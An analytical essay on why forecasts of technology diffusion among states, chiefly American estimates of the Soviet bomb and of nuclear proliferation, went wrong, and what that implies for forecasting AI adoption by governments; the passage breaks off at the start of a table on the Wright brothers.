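# How forecasters have misjudged the spread of technology among states, and what this means for forecasting AI

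## What a forecast of a technology's spread has to predict

The diffusion of a technology is its spread from those who first had it to others. Researchers measure it by who has the technology, who uses it and how intensively. Most of their work concerns firms and households, such as how fast American farmers took up hybrid corn, but states take up technologies too, and governments have long tried to guess how soon others will acquire technologies they already have. They can hardly avoid guessing, because an export ban is worthwhile only if rivals would need years to build their own version, and a treaty among three powers achieves little if thirty states will soon hold the weapon it covers. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an essay on the American atomic monopoly, the historian Gordin argues that nobody can choose a policy on such matters without at least an implicit forecast.

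Forecasts of how technologies spread among states have a poor reputation. American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have the atomic bomb ranged from two years to never, and most were too long. A 2019 count of states using AI surveillance also found that the technology had spread further than expected. Other forecasters made the opposite error and expected dozens of nuclear states. Very often forecasters did not say what they were predicting, and without knowing that, we cannot tell which error is more common.

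### Five different events

"Country X will have it in five years" can refer to at least five events.

One is the first working system: somebody, somewhere, makes the technology work. In AI, this happens when a firm trains a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at that date. (Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.)

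Another thing to predict is when a second actor becomes able to make the technology. The lag is the time between the first actor reaching a level of capability and another actor reaching that same level. It has to be measured at a fixed level because the leader will have moved on by the time the follower arrives. A laboratory that is always a year behind never catches the leader, but it still gets every capability the leader had a year later.

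A state can also buy or copy a system that it could not have made, and both are possible with AI. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with the necessary hardware, run. A ministry that has copied one onto its own machines keeps it whatever the developer later decides. If it instead buys access to a foreign model, it sends its queries to computers abroad, and the supplier can end the service.

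Regular use by a state comes later and requires more. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that a state adopting a military innovation needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations. A contract meets only the first requirement. For AI, regular use means that officials, police officers or soldiers routinely work with a model and have written procedures for using it.

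The last thing to predict is use by many states. Measuring this means counting states, so someone has to decide how many is "many" and how much a state must use the technology to be counted.

The events need not come in this order, and the time between them depends on the technology. No state has offered finished atomic bombs on the open market, so having a bomb and being able to make one have gone closely together. With AI, a government can use a foreign model in its tax office even if it has no prospect of training a comparable one. A forecaster who uses the bomb as a precedent for AI should say which event is being compared, because a second state may start using AI very soon after the first even if it takes a long time for a second state to make it.

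Gordin calls the failure to distinguish such events the "problem of specification". "Five years" until the Soviets had a bomb could mean five years to the basic knowledge, a working reactor, a first test, a sizable stockpile or a means of delivery. Most estimators didn't specify which they meant. They and their audience took comfort in seeming to agree on a number, although the estimators' reasons differed and sometimes contradicted each other.

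Forecasts about AI have the same problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products or workflows, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They note that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap may not all be expected delay between a capability and its use, because Sarma and colleagues also class it as an effect of how the survey framed its questions. Still, a reader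 who knew only the 2047 date would have a badly incomplete idea of what those researchers believed.

Even use alone can be measured in ways that give different answers. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* says AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look at hours instead of users. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, against 20% for personal computers after three years. But most of those people used it rarely, so their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The essay suggests that AI may well have spread more slowly than the personal computer if measured by intensity of use. Usage has changed since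 2024, but the same problem arises when counting states that use AI. A simple count would include both a country where one ministry has run a six-month trial and a country whose border police consult a model for every traveller.

### An invented case

Suppose that in 2030 a firm in one country trains a model that can check customs declarations without human help. An official in that country writes, "Other states are ten years from having this." Events then unfold as follows.

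| Event | Year it happens | Error of the forecast "2040" |
|---|---|---|
| A firm abroad trains a model of the same level | 2032 | 8 years too late |
| A foreign state first downloads such a model or buys access | 2033 | 7 years too late |
| A foreign customs service first uses one every day | 2038 | 2 years too late |
| A hundred customs services use one every day | 2046 | 6 years too early |

The official's one-sentence forecast was far too slow, nearly right or much too fast, depending on what he meant. A historian could quote it as evidence that officials underestimate foreigners or as an example of technological hype.

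### Measuring the error

The table measures error in years, as the forecast date minus the actual date, so a forecaster whose date is too late has underestimated the spread. The other measure fixes the date and compares the forecast number of states with the actual number. Suppose the official had also written that no other state would have the model by the end of 2035. If "have" meant having downloaded one or bought access, and 45 states had done so by then, his forecast was 45 states too low. If it meant daily use by a customs service, his forecast was exactly right, because the first case came in 2038.

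Neither the error in years nor the error in the number of states is enough on its own. The error in years cannot be calculated if the event never happens. Forecasts of dozens of nuclear states, for example, have not come true, so we cannot say how many years too early they were, but we can compare the forecast number with the actual number on the date the forecaster gave. But the error in the number of states depends heavily on the date chosen, because of the usual shape of adoption over time.

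That shape is an S-curve. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004), a survey of the economics of the subject, describes adoption that starts slowly, accelerates as the technology spreads among possible users, and slows again when few non-users remain. In Hall's example, electric motors supplied about 4% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1898. Their share climbed until about 1940 and levelled off at around 90%, presumably because other motors suited some specialised jobs better. Economists have two standard explanations for the curve. In one, users differ in how much they would gain, and each adopts once the gain exceeds a cost that is steady or falling. In the other, users may all gain equally but learn of the technology from their neighbours, so awareness spreads much like an infection.

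If a forecaster's timing is off by two years, the forecast will be wrong by four states at the start of the curve, if two states a year are adopting, and by thirty in the steep middle, if fifteen a year are. Near the top, timing hardly matters, and almost all the error comes from misjudging the ceiling, the number of adopters at which the curve levels off. Hall separately considers when to expect the ceiling to fall short of the whole population of potential users. Early data help little in estimating the ceiling, because three adopters in the first five years could be the beginning of a curve that stops at ten states or of one that stops at 150. Forecasters who extend the slow start in a straight line will tend to predict too few adopters, and those who assume that every state able to adopt will do so will tend to predict too many.

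Adopters also seldom abandon a technology. Hall attributes this to sunk costs, since the buyer pays for equipment and learning at the start and cannot recover the money by giving the technology up. Reversals are more likely where those costs are low and the benefits uncertain. This may be true for some governments that buy access to a foreign AI model, so the number of states using AI could conceivably fall as well as rise.

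### Forecasts that nobody can score

Computing either error requires a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether a forecast came true. Most old forecasts have none. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from past forecasts made ten or more years ahead but found that he could learn very little, largely because of their wording. Some were clear enough to check, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But a 1964 forecast had a central data storage facility "with wide access" in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet may fit that description in one decade if "wide" means thousands of people, but only much later if it means billions.

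Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check if the data are missing. One forecast made in 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check such claims had to guess to some extent, because their sources had figures for other years but not for 2000. Forecasts about states and AI are more likely to have this problem than forecasts about cities, because police forces and armies don't usually publish lists of the software they run. If a forecast can only be checked against such a list, we may never find out whether it was right.

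A usable criterion for the spread of AI might read: "By 31 December 2030, at least 40 UN member states will have a national ministry that runs a language model daily on state-owned computers, according to a named annual survey." This specifies the event, the threshold, the date and the source of the answer. The forecaster should also give a probability. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50% confidence and badly if she claimed 90%. He found that the long-range forecasting exercises he examined usually gave no probabilities.

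However, making a question precise can make it less informative. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which the site defined by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor object that passing exams reveals little about whether a machine can replace a professional, so the question is easy to score but nearly useless for judging AI's effects. Sarma and colleagues add that a criterion narrow enough to check is usually easier to meet than the broad idea behind it, so dates from forecasting platforms are probably too early. Forecasters of AI's spread among states may be tempted to count signed contracts or published national strategies, which are easy to verify but can come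 years before any civil servant works differently.

### Famous mistakes and what hindsight does to them

Even if every forecast came with a resolution criterion, a writer could still reach the wrong conclusion by choosing which forecasts to look at. Suppose that, of 200 forecasts, 60 predicted too slow a spread, 60 predicted too fast a spread and 80 were about right. A writer who accurately quoted 20 of the slow ones would make it seem that forecasters tend to underestimate the speed of spread, though the full set shows no such tendency. This is selection bias, a false pattern created by picking cases that show it. Muehlhauser found that people who think long-range forecasting is feasible list forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list the ones that were badly wrong.

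The case of the atomic bomb is open to this suspicion. People retell the American estimates of the 1940s partly because the Soviet test came as a shock. Gordin mentions in passing that the Americans publicly announced China's first test a few weeks before it took place in 1964. That success gets far less attention, and a collection of famous errors would leave it out. Well-documented failures can show how forecasts go wrong and suggest causes, but they can't show how often forecasts go wrong or in which direction they tend to err. Estimating that requires a sample of forecasts chosen without regard to how things turned out, such as every forecast in a given set of documents.

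Hindsight also makes an outcome seem to have been more likely than it seemed beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003; first published in 1975), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes. One account described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read the same account and were told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons across the accounts and outcomes, hearing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated chance, by 10.8 percentage points on average, even though most of the reported outcomes were false. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more the report of it shifted the students' judgement. When Fischhoff told other people an outcome and asked them to answer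 as if they had not been told, they overestimated what they would have known.

It is uncertain how firmly to rely on this finding. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce the work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, repeating the second experiment with 890 people, but the other two attempts failed, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. The effect may be smaller or more fragile than the original figures suggest. It is still a reason to prefer estimates that people wrote down at the time to their later memories of what they had expected, and to be wary of the feeling that a forecaster "should have seen it coming". It is not evidence that forecasters lean towards "too slow", since hindsight would make an unforeseen failure look as obvious as an unforeseen success.

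### The claims to test

The common remark that technology always spreads faster than experts expect combines three claims that need different evidence. The first and narrowest is that early developers, the people, firms or states among the first to make a technology work, underestimate how soon others will follow. Researchers can test this in archives, provided they include cases in which nobody was surprised. The second is that forecasters in general underestimate how fast technology spreads. This could be false even if the first claim is true, since most forecasters never developed anything. Testing it requires whole collections of forecasts, including those that predicted spread too early as well as too late. The third is that some forecasting methods err less than others. This could be true even if forecasters don't tend to err in one direction, because a method can be badly wrong in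 both. Researchers can test it by giving each method only the data available at some past date and comparing its forecast with what followed.

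## The archive record: American forecasts of who would get the atomic bomb

In the late 1940s, the American government faced an easy version of the forecasting problem, because it had to consider only one rival, the Soviet Union, and one technology, which its scientists understood completely. Even so, most forecasts put the Soviet bomb too late, and over the next thirty years most forecasts of how many other states would get the bomb were too high.

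### A Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

Even before the United States had built an atomic bomb, Americans disagreed about how long their monopoly on it would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, of the government's wartime research office, wrote to the Secretary of War to persuade senior officials that a lasting monopoly was impossible. Burr (2005) notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* that two historians trace the memorandum to alarm at President Roosevelt's belief that Britain and the United States could keep the bomb to themselves.

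In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bomb, argued in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) against a surprise attack on Japan, partly because it would start an arms race. They estimated that other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even.

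The table compares their shorter figure with later ones. Most of the later figures come from Gordin and from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), a study by a member of the agency's history staff. Groves's 1948 forecast comes from Houghton's *(W)Archives* (2014), a historian's column on old intelligence documents. Errors are measured in years from the Soviet test of 29 August 1949 and rounded.

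| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | 3 or 4 years after the weapon is first shown | 1 too early, or correct |
| 28 Sept 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 3 to 6 too late |
| 9 Oct 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years, depending on effort | 1 to 16 too late |
| 18 Oct 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 6 years | 2 too late |
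| 29 Nov 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter" | 11 to 16 too late |
| 10 Dec 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | "perhaps two years" | 2 too early |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | about 2 too late |
| 31 Oct 1946 | Central Intelligence Group, forerunner of the CIA | Some time between 1950 and 1953 | up to 4 too late |
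| 14 Apr 1948 | J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory | Not "for a long time to come" | no date to score |
| 1 May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | At least 4 years, and no surprise if not before 1970 | 3 to 20 too late |
| June 1948 | Groves | Not within ten years of August 1945, even with American blueprints | at least 6 too late |
| 1 July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably | 1 and 4 too late |
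| 6 Nov 1948 | William Laurence, journalist | About 4 years | 3 too late |

Only Vandenberg and Franck's committee avoided giving a date that was too late, but Vandenberg and one committee member later gave longer estimates. By the following April, Vandenberg was saying it could take up to five years. Szilard, who had sat on the committee in June, told Congress in October that it would take six. The CIA last repeated its mid-1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

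Groves gave three ranges in nine weeks, each with a different condition. His September range assumed a peacetime programme. He also mentioned five years for a major effort, which is what actually happened. If he meant five years in total, that forecast was only a year late, but he may have meant five years for the industry on top of three for the science, which gives 1953. In October he said the answer depended on how "all-out" the effort was, and in November he assumed complete secrecy. Houghton, like many others, gives Groves's estimate as 20 years without mentioning the conditions.

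### What the manufacturers told Groves

Groves thought the Soviets could not build the factories needed for a bomb, though he did not expect the physics to delay them for long. He had asked the firms that built the American factories. On 21 May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Read recalled that when DuPont built an ammonia plant in Moscow, the mechanics were so poor that they let the machinery "pound itself to death". He thought the Soviets would never reproduce Hanford, even with the exact plans.

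On 1 June four more executives spoke to the Interim Committee, a group of American leaders discussing postwar nuclear policy. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, if they already had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought they would need at least three years, with German help, to get an electromagnetic plant for separating uranium fully operational. James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium by passing it as a gas through millions of very fine barriers, and five years for the barriers alone. James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that Soviet industry could make precise enough equipment.

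According to Houghton, Groves grew more confident of his long estimate with each witness. Yet the testimony did not support an estimate of twenty years. These plants belonged to different routes to a bomb, and a state needs only the quickest one. A country with its own Hanford can make a plutonium bomb without solving Rafferty's barrier problem, and the first Soviet bomb did use plutonium. Carpenter's estimate of "at least" four or five years pointed to 1949 or 1950 at the earliest. He had assumed that the Soviets had the plans, and Soviet spies had by then obtained a good deal of information about the American programme.

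Houghton blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will approach a task the way one's own side did and under the same limits. In the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948, for example, Groves wrote that the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had needed 12,000 construction drawings and that the blueprints for the rest of Oak Ridge would cover about 500 acres. Carpenter had likewise pointed to the 10,000 to 15,000 companies that helped DuPont finish Hanford on time. Both men treated the amount of work the Americans had done as the amount the task required. But the Americans had pursued several routes at once because they did not know which would work, and after Hiroshima and Nagasaki everyone knew that both uranium and plutonium bombs worked.

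Mirror-imaging explains only part of the error, and Groves's forecast would have been more accurate if he had also assumed that the Soviets would match the American pace. The Americans took about three and a half years. If Groves had assumed that the Soviets would start in August 1945 and take just as long, he would have forecast early 1949, about six months too early. Instead he assumed they would use the American method, then added many years because he thought Soviet engineers and scientists were bad at their jobs. He was right that they would not be faster than his own people. Gordin notes that no state has ever built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project.

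### The uranium calculation

Groves had another reason for confidence, which he could not mention in public. Through the Combined Development Trust, he controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. He had also tried to keep German supplies from the Soviets. Houghton's dissertation *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013) describes how 612 American bombers attacked a uranium factory at Oranienburg, near Berlin, in March 1945, because the Soviet army was going to reach it first. A month later, a British and American team removed about 1,100 tons of uranium ore from Stassfurt, which was about to become part of the Soviet zone.

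Known deposits were a poor guide to how much uranium existed. Before the war its main use was as a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it, and most assumed it was rare. The Franck Report had warned against relying on a monopoly of the ore, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and the chance that it held no large deposits was too small to be a basis for security. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals.

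The CIA's forecasting office took its figures for Soviet uranium from prewar geological surveys, and Steury shows that it kept them despite contrary evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had begun producing very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January the shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Pure calcium can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury says there could be no other use for so much of it. Calculations based on the calcium suggested that the Soviets might be producing 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

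The geological figures contradicted the calcium figures, and the analysts kept the geological ones. In a report of 1 June 1947, they acknowledged that the calcium implied two large plutonium reactors, but said the estimated Soviet ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They concluded that the Soviets probably had only a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test in July 1945, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950, which they called "the absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested their bomb about four months before that.

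This calculation is an example of mirror-imaging. The analysts thought that the Soviets could at best match the American pace, although the Soviets had advantages that the Americans had lacked in 1942. They had a published American account of the project and the help of German specialists, and they knew that a bomb would work. Some of the Germans came from the firm whose Oranienburg factory the Americans had bombed. They were now making uranium at Elektrostal, near Moscow, and in July 1947 three railway wagons of calcium from Bitterfeld left for their plant.

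Even then, the CIA moved its forecast to a later date. In December 1947 it called a Soviet bomb before 1953 "doubtful" and one before 1951 almost impossible. Steury thinks the analysts probably trusted Western export controls to slow the Soviets down. He also suggests that the analysts, who were physicists and engineers, many from the Manhattan Project, may have been more comfortable with hard data than with reports from spies. Inattention may also have contributed. The office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

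### What the estimates left out

Forecasters hardly considered Soviet espionage, although Groves had known since 1942 that the Soviets were trying to learn the project's secrets. Army investigators later discovered that members of a Berkeley laboratory had passed secret information to a local Communist Party leader. Gordin finds that Groves, who knew more about the espionage than any other forecaster, seems not to have considered it in his estimates. The CIA still believed in 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying.

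American forecasters knew about the spies but wrongly believed that factories and ore would take up nearly all the time needed to build a bomb, so stolen designs would save very little. Groves argued in 1948 that even complete blueprints would not have given the Soviets a bomb within ten years. The CIA's analysts likewise reasoned that the lack of rich ore cancelled out any benefit from spies or German scientists.

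Gordin considers Stalin's power over the Soviet economy the most important factor. Groves asked what a poor, war-damaged country could do in normal circumstances. But Stalin could put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population, take industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia. He could do this while keeping his army mobilised and without facing unrest at home. Groves said twice in 1945 that the date depended on effort, but he didn't expect effort on that scale.

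Gordin also argues that forecasters' dates moved later as time passed, because people who said "five years" in 1945 said the same in 1947 and 1949. The estimates in the table support this only partly. Szilard in 1945 and Bethe and Seitz in 1946 expected a bomb in 1951, while in 1948 Laurence expected one in 1952 and Compton in 1952 at the earliest. The expected date therefore moved by about one year in three. The CIA's dates stayed between 1950 and 1953, although its analysts came to favour the later end of that range. Some of the movement may also be due to forecasters predicting different events. Vandenberg's two years were for working out "this atom science", while the CIA's 1948 dates were for an explosion.

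### Secrets and long estimates

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer and less accurate estimates than the less informed. Groves, who knew everything about the project, gave some of the longest. Compton and Oppenheimer, who knew large parts of it, also expected a long wait.

The pattern rests on about ten people, and some of them don't fit it. Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos but still said five years. Bush and Conant helped direct the whole programme but thought a lasting monopoly impossible. Access to secrets was also correlated with profession. Groves was an engineer who had built the Pentagon, and he saw the bomb as an enormous construction job. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues between the wars and thought them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos. It is hard to tell whether Groves's access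 to secrets or his training contributed more to his long estimates.

Still, the secrets could have misled him, because nearly all of them concerned the difficulty of the task, such as the size of the factories and how little uranium the Allies had left for anyone else. He had no comparable information about Soviet progress, because the Americans had no agents inside the Soviet Union. Someone who keeps learning about obstacles but never hears how the other side is overcoming them will tend to lengthen their estimate. Secrecy also prevented agencies from pooling what they knew, which left each free to favour the date that suited it. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, perhaps afraid of becoming obsolete, expected it much later.

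The long estimates then weakened the intelligence that could have corrected them. During the war, Groves's intelligence staff had correctly established that the German bomb programme was far behind. Houghton describes how the government dismantled much of that organisation after the war and rebuilt it slowly, because its leaders assumed they had years or even decades before a Soviet bomb. Poor intelligence led to more long estimates, which made the rebuilding seem less urgent.

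Gordin defends Groves by pointing out that the obstacles Groves named were real. The uranium shortage, the ruined heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviets more than anything else. The physicists came closer to the right date because Stalin overcame those obstacles by force, which they had not foreseen either. So their success is weak evidence that they understood the problem better than Groves did. Anyone who applied the same reasoning to a country whose government cared less about having the bomb would have predicted a bomb far too early.

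### Too many nuclear states

Many forecasters later made that mistake. In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) surveyed declassified American estimates and English-language studies from six decades and found that they generally predicted far more nuclear states than there turned out to be. Independent experts were less accurate than the intelligence agencies.

The best-known example is President Kennedy's remark at a press conference in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A month earlier, his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had sent him a memo naming eight more states that might get them within ten years. The forecasts in the next table come from Yusuf. Most of the outcomes come from an essay in the magazine Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist. He counts nine nuclear-armed states today.

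| Forecast | States expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 able to make a few bombs within five years | France and China had tested by 1965. India followed in 1974 and the other nine never did. |
| McNamara, February 1963 | 8 new ones by 1973 | 2: China and Israel |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 by the 1970s | 6 at the end of 1973 |
| US intelligence estimate, 1966 | Only India in the next several years | India tested in 1974, but Israel had secretly built a bomb in 1967. |
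| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | 32 by 1995 | 10 states have ever built one. |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 with the potential and the incentives | 2: Pakistan and South Africa |

Yusuf takes Kennedy to have meant new nuclear states. Even if Kennedy meant the total, his range was 9 to 19 states too high at the end of 1973. Extending the rate at which states had acquired the bomb up to 1963 would have given a much lower number. The CIA's 1975 list included states that did not go on to build a bomb and omitted North Korea, which did.

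American analysts also overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. In 1957 they forecast up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the Soviets had only four by then. But according to Yusuf, analysts underestimated the number of Soviet medium-range missiles throughout the Cold War.

American analysts could also underestimate a determined state. In 1957 American intelligence put China in the lowest group of candidates, more than a decade from starting a weapons programme. By 1960 it correctly expected a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964. But in 1962 it decided that the test might come several years after 1963, because the Soviets were withdrawing their help and the Chinese appeared to be having technical trouble. China tested a bomb in 1964, using highly enriched uranium that the CIA had not expected to be ready before 1966. As with the Soviet Union,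 the analysts had added up the obstacles facing a government that badly wanted the bomb and predicted too late a date.

### Ability and intention

A state gets the bomb only if it can build one and decides to. In 1945 few people doubted that the Soviet Union would want the bomb, so the forecasts depended mainly on Soviet ability, which most forecasters underrated. By 1960 the ability was spreading quickly, helped by an American programme that supplied other countries with civilian nuclear technology. Forecasters could draw up plausible lists of states able to build a bomb, but many then assumed that the states on these lists would build one.

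Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had so far resisted the temptation. There were only a few cases to go on, and at least one contradicted him. Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, who surveyed the possible nuclear states in 1962, judged that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 but was hostile to having one. The National Planning Association identified its twelve states in 1960 from measures of technology and industry, which do not show whether a government wants the weapon.

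McNamara did consider what governments wanted. His memorandum rated China's motivation as high, Israel's and Egypt's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and that of all the other potential newcomers as low or unclear. A reader who counted only the three most motivated countries would have expected three new nuclear states, and two of the three did get the bomb. Kennedy didn't mention these differences in motivation in public, and Yusuf believes that his silence made independent experts more afraid of rapid spread.

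Forecasters made opposite errors in the 1940s and the 1960s, but both errors came from concentrating on technical ability. In the 1940s they overrated the obstacles facing a government that was set on having the bomb, and in the 1960s they expected bombs from governments that were undecided or unwilling and never built them. In terms of the S-curve, the first error was about the timing and the second was about the ceiling. The Soviet bomb may have contributed to the second error. Robichaud observes that Stalin's success showed the technical barriers to be weaker than people had thought, and some forecasters may have concluded that hardly any barriers were left.

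The CIA's 1975 list needs a different explanation, because its analysts did consider incentives. They were writing a year after India's test, which had made further spread seem much more likely. Other forecasters of the time predicted chains in which each new nuclear state would frighten its neighbours into following. One chain, published in 1977, ran from India through Pakistan and Iran to the Arab states and Israel, and then to Brazil and Argentina. If each step in such a chain has a 50% chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the fifth is about 3%, but a reader who finds every step plausible can easily believe the whole chain.

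### Whether the forecasts defeated themselves

A defender of the pessimists can reply that their forecasts proved false because governments heard that dozens of states might get the bomb and acted to prevent it. Much of the evidence for this reply comes from Robichaud. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union expected a wave of new nuclear states and together negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without the bomb promised not to acquire it. After India's test, the supplier states restricted nuclear exports, the United States renewed its promises to defend allies that did without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa acquired the bomb after 1974, and South Africa later gave it up.

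This defence is credible for the CIA's 1975 list, since most of these measures came later and were aimed at states like those on it. It is weaker for the 1963 forecasts. McNamara's ten-year forecast period ended in 1973, before the export controls existed. The treaty was only five years old by then and, in Robichaud's judgement, more of a signal than a barrier. India, Israel and South Africa, all on McNamara's list, had declined to join. Something other than the treaty and the export controls must explain most of the gap between the 1963 forecasts and the actual number of nuclear states in 1973.

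Part of the explanation is that many governments had little wish for the bomb. In 1962, six years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Beaton and Maddox described the mood in eight of their ten candidate states as non-nuclear. Two of the eight, India and Israel, later built a bomb. American protection had probably helped to form that mood. US intelligence argued in 1960 that the European states would resist the temptation as long as they trusted American guarantees. The forecasts of the 1960s can't have prompted the NATO guarantee, which dated from 1949, but they may have encouraged Washington to keep it credible.

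McNamara's number may have been a forecast for a world without a test ban. His memorandum was called "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement", which suggests that he was comparing two policies. Later in 1963 governments signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. A forecast of what will happen without a policy isn't wrong if the policy is adopted and the predicted outcome doesn't occur. Franck and colleagues' forecast of three or four years also assumed that there would be no agreement on nuclear arms, and that assumption held.

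Some forecasts prompt actions that change the outcome, and those actions can push it in opposite directions. Yusuf finds that exaggerated estimates of Soviet forces strengthened the case for arms control and also gave the American military a reason to build a larger arsenal than deterrence required. In the late 1960s, analysts expected the Soviets to have as many as 7,000 anti-missile launchers. Treaties in the 1970s limited each superpower to one site, and the Soviets kept about 100 launchers. Nobody knows how many they would have built without the treaties.

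This uncertainty makes the defence easy to abuse, since anyone whose warning doesn't come true can say that people heeded it. To test the defence, a historian would have to search the files of states that gave up a weapons programme for evidence that foreign pressure or promises changed their leaders' minds. Robichaud says that about a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s onwards, so there are cases to examine. Forecasters can make such claims easier to test by giving one estimate for unchanged policy and another for the policy under discussion.

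### What the archives can settle

Archives show how forecasters reasoned. In the CIA's report of June 1947, analysts rejected the calcium evidence because it conflicted with their figure for uranium, then used the American timetable to reach a date. If we had only the date, we might blame the mistake on bad luck or contempt for the Soviets. Archives also let us check forecasts that people might later remember as better than they were. At a hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer heard a letter of his read aloud, in which he had written that the Soviets would not have a bomb for a long time, and he called this "a bad guess."

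These forecasts are much weaker evidence of how common an error is, even apart from the selection bias of studying a famous surprise. The thirteen rows of the first table are not thirteen independent tests, because Groves accounts for four of them, and the forecasters read the same news and in many cases had worked on the same project. Yusuf's survey is much broader, but it leaves out what Soviet and Chinese forecasters expected.

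The bomb is also an odd technology to generalise from. Robichaud points out that jet engines, microwave ovens, radar and electronic computers appeared in the same decade and spread throughout the world. Even with a complete set of nuclear forecasts, we could not tell whether people who worked on those inventions also overestimated how long others would take to get them.

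## The archive record: aeroplanes, computers, mobile telephones and encryption

A state that wanted an atomic bomb had to build one, but it could buy an aeroplane, a computer or a telephone network from a foreign firm, or copy one that somebody else had shown to work. Several people who developed these technologies, or advised those who did, guessed how far they would spread. Some of their guesses survive in letters from the time, while others are known only from people who repeated them decades later, and at least one of the most famous is probably a legend.

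### The Wright brothers' five years

Wilbur and Orville Wright made their first powered flights in December 1903. By October 1905, Wilbur could fly 24 miles in circles over a pasture near Dayton, Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly*. The brothers then stopped flying and spent more than two years trying to sell the machine.

Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who had built gliders, advised the Wright brothers by post. On 15 February 1904 he wrote to Wilbur that the brothers were so far ahead that their rivals "cannot catch up". By October 1906 he was warning them that the Europeans were catching up. Wilbur replied that "no one will be able to develop a practical flyer within five years." Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Failed* quotes the reply, and *Winter and Spring*, a timeline of early aviation, dates it to the same month.

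On 23 October 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew 60 metres in public, and on 12 November he flew 220 metres. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Europe Spreads Its Wings* describes his machine as cumbersome and uncontrollable, and he gave it up within months. Whether these flights refuted Wilbur depends on the meaning of "practical", which he did not define. The table applies four possible definitions.

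| Test of a "practical flyer" | First rival to pass it | Error of the forecast |
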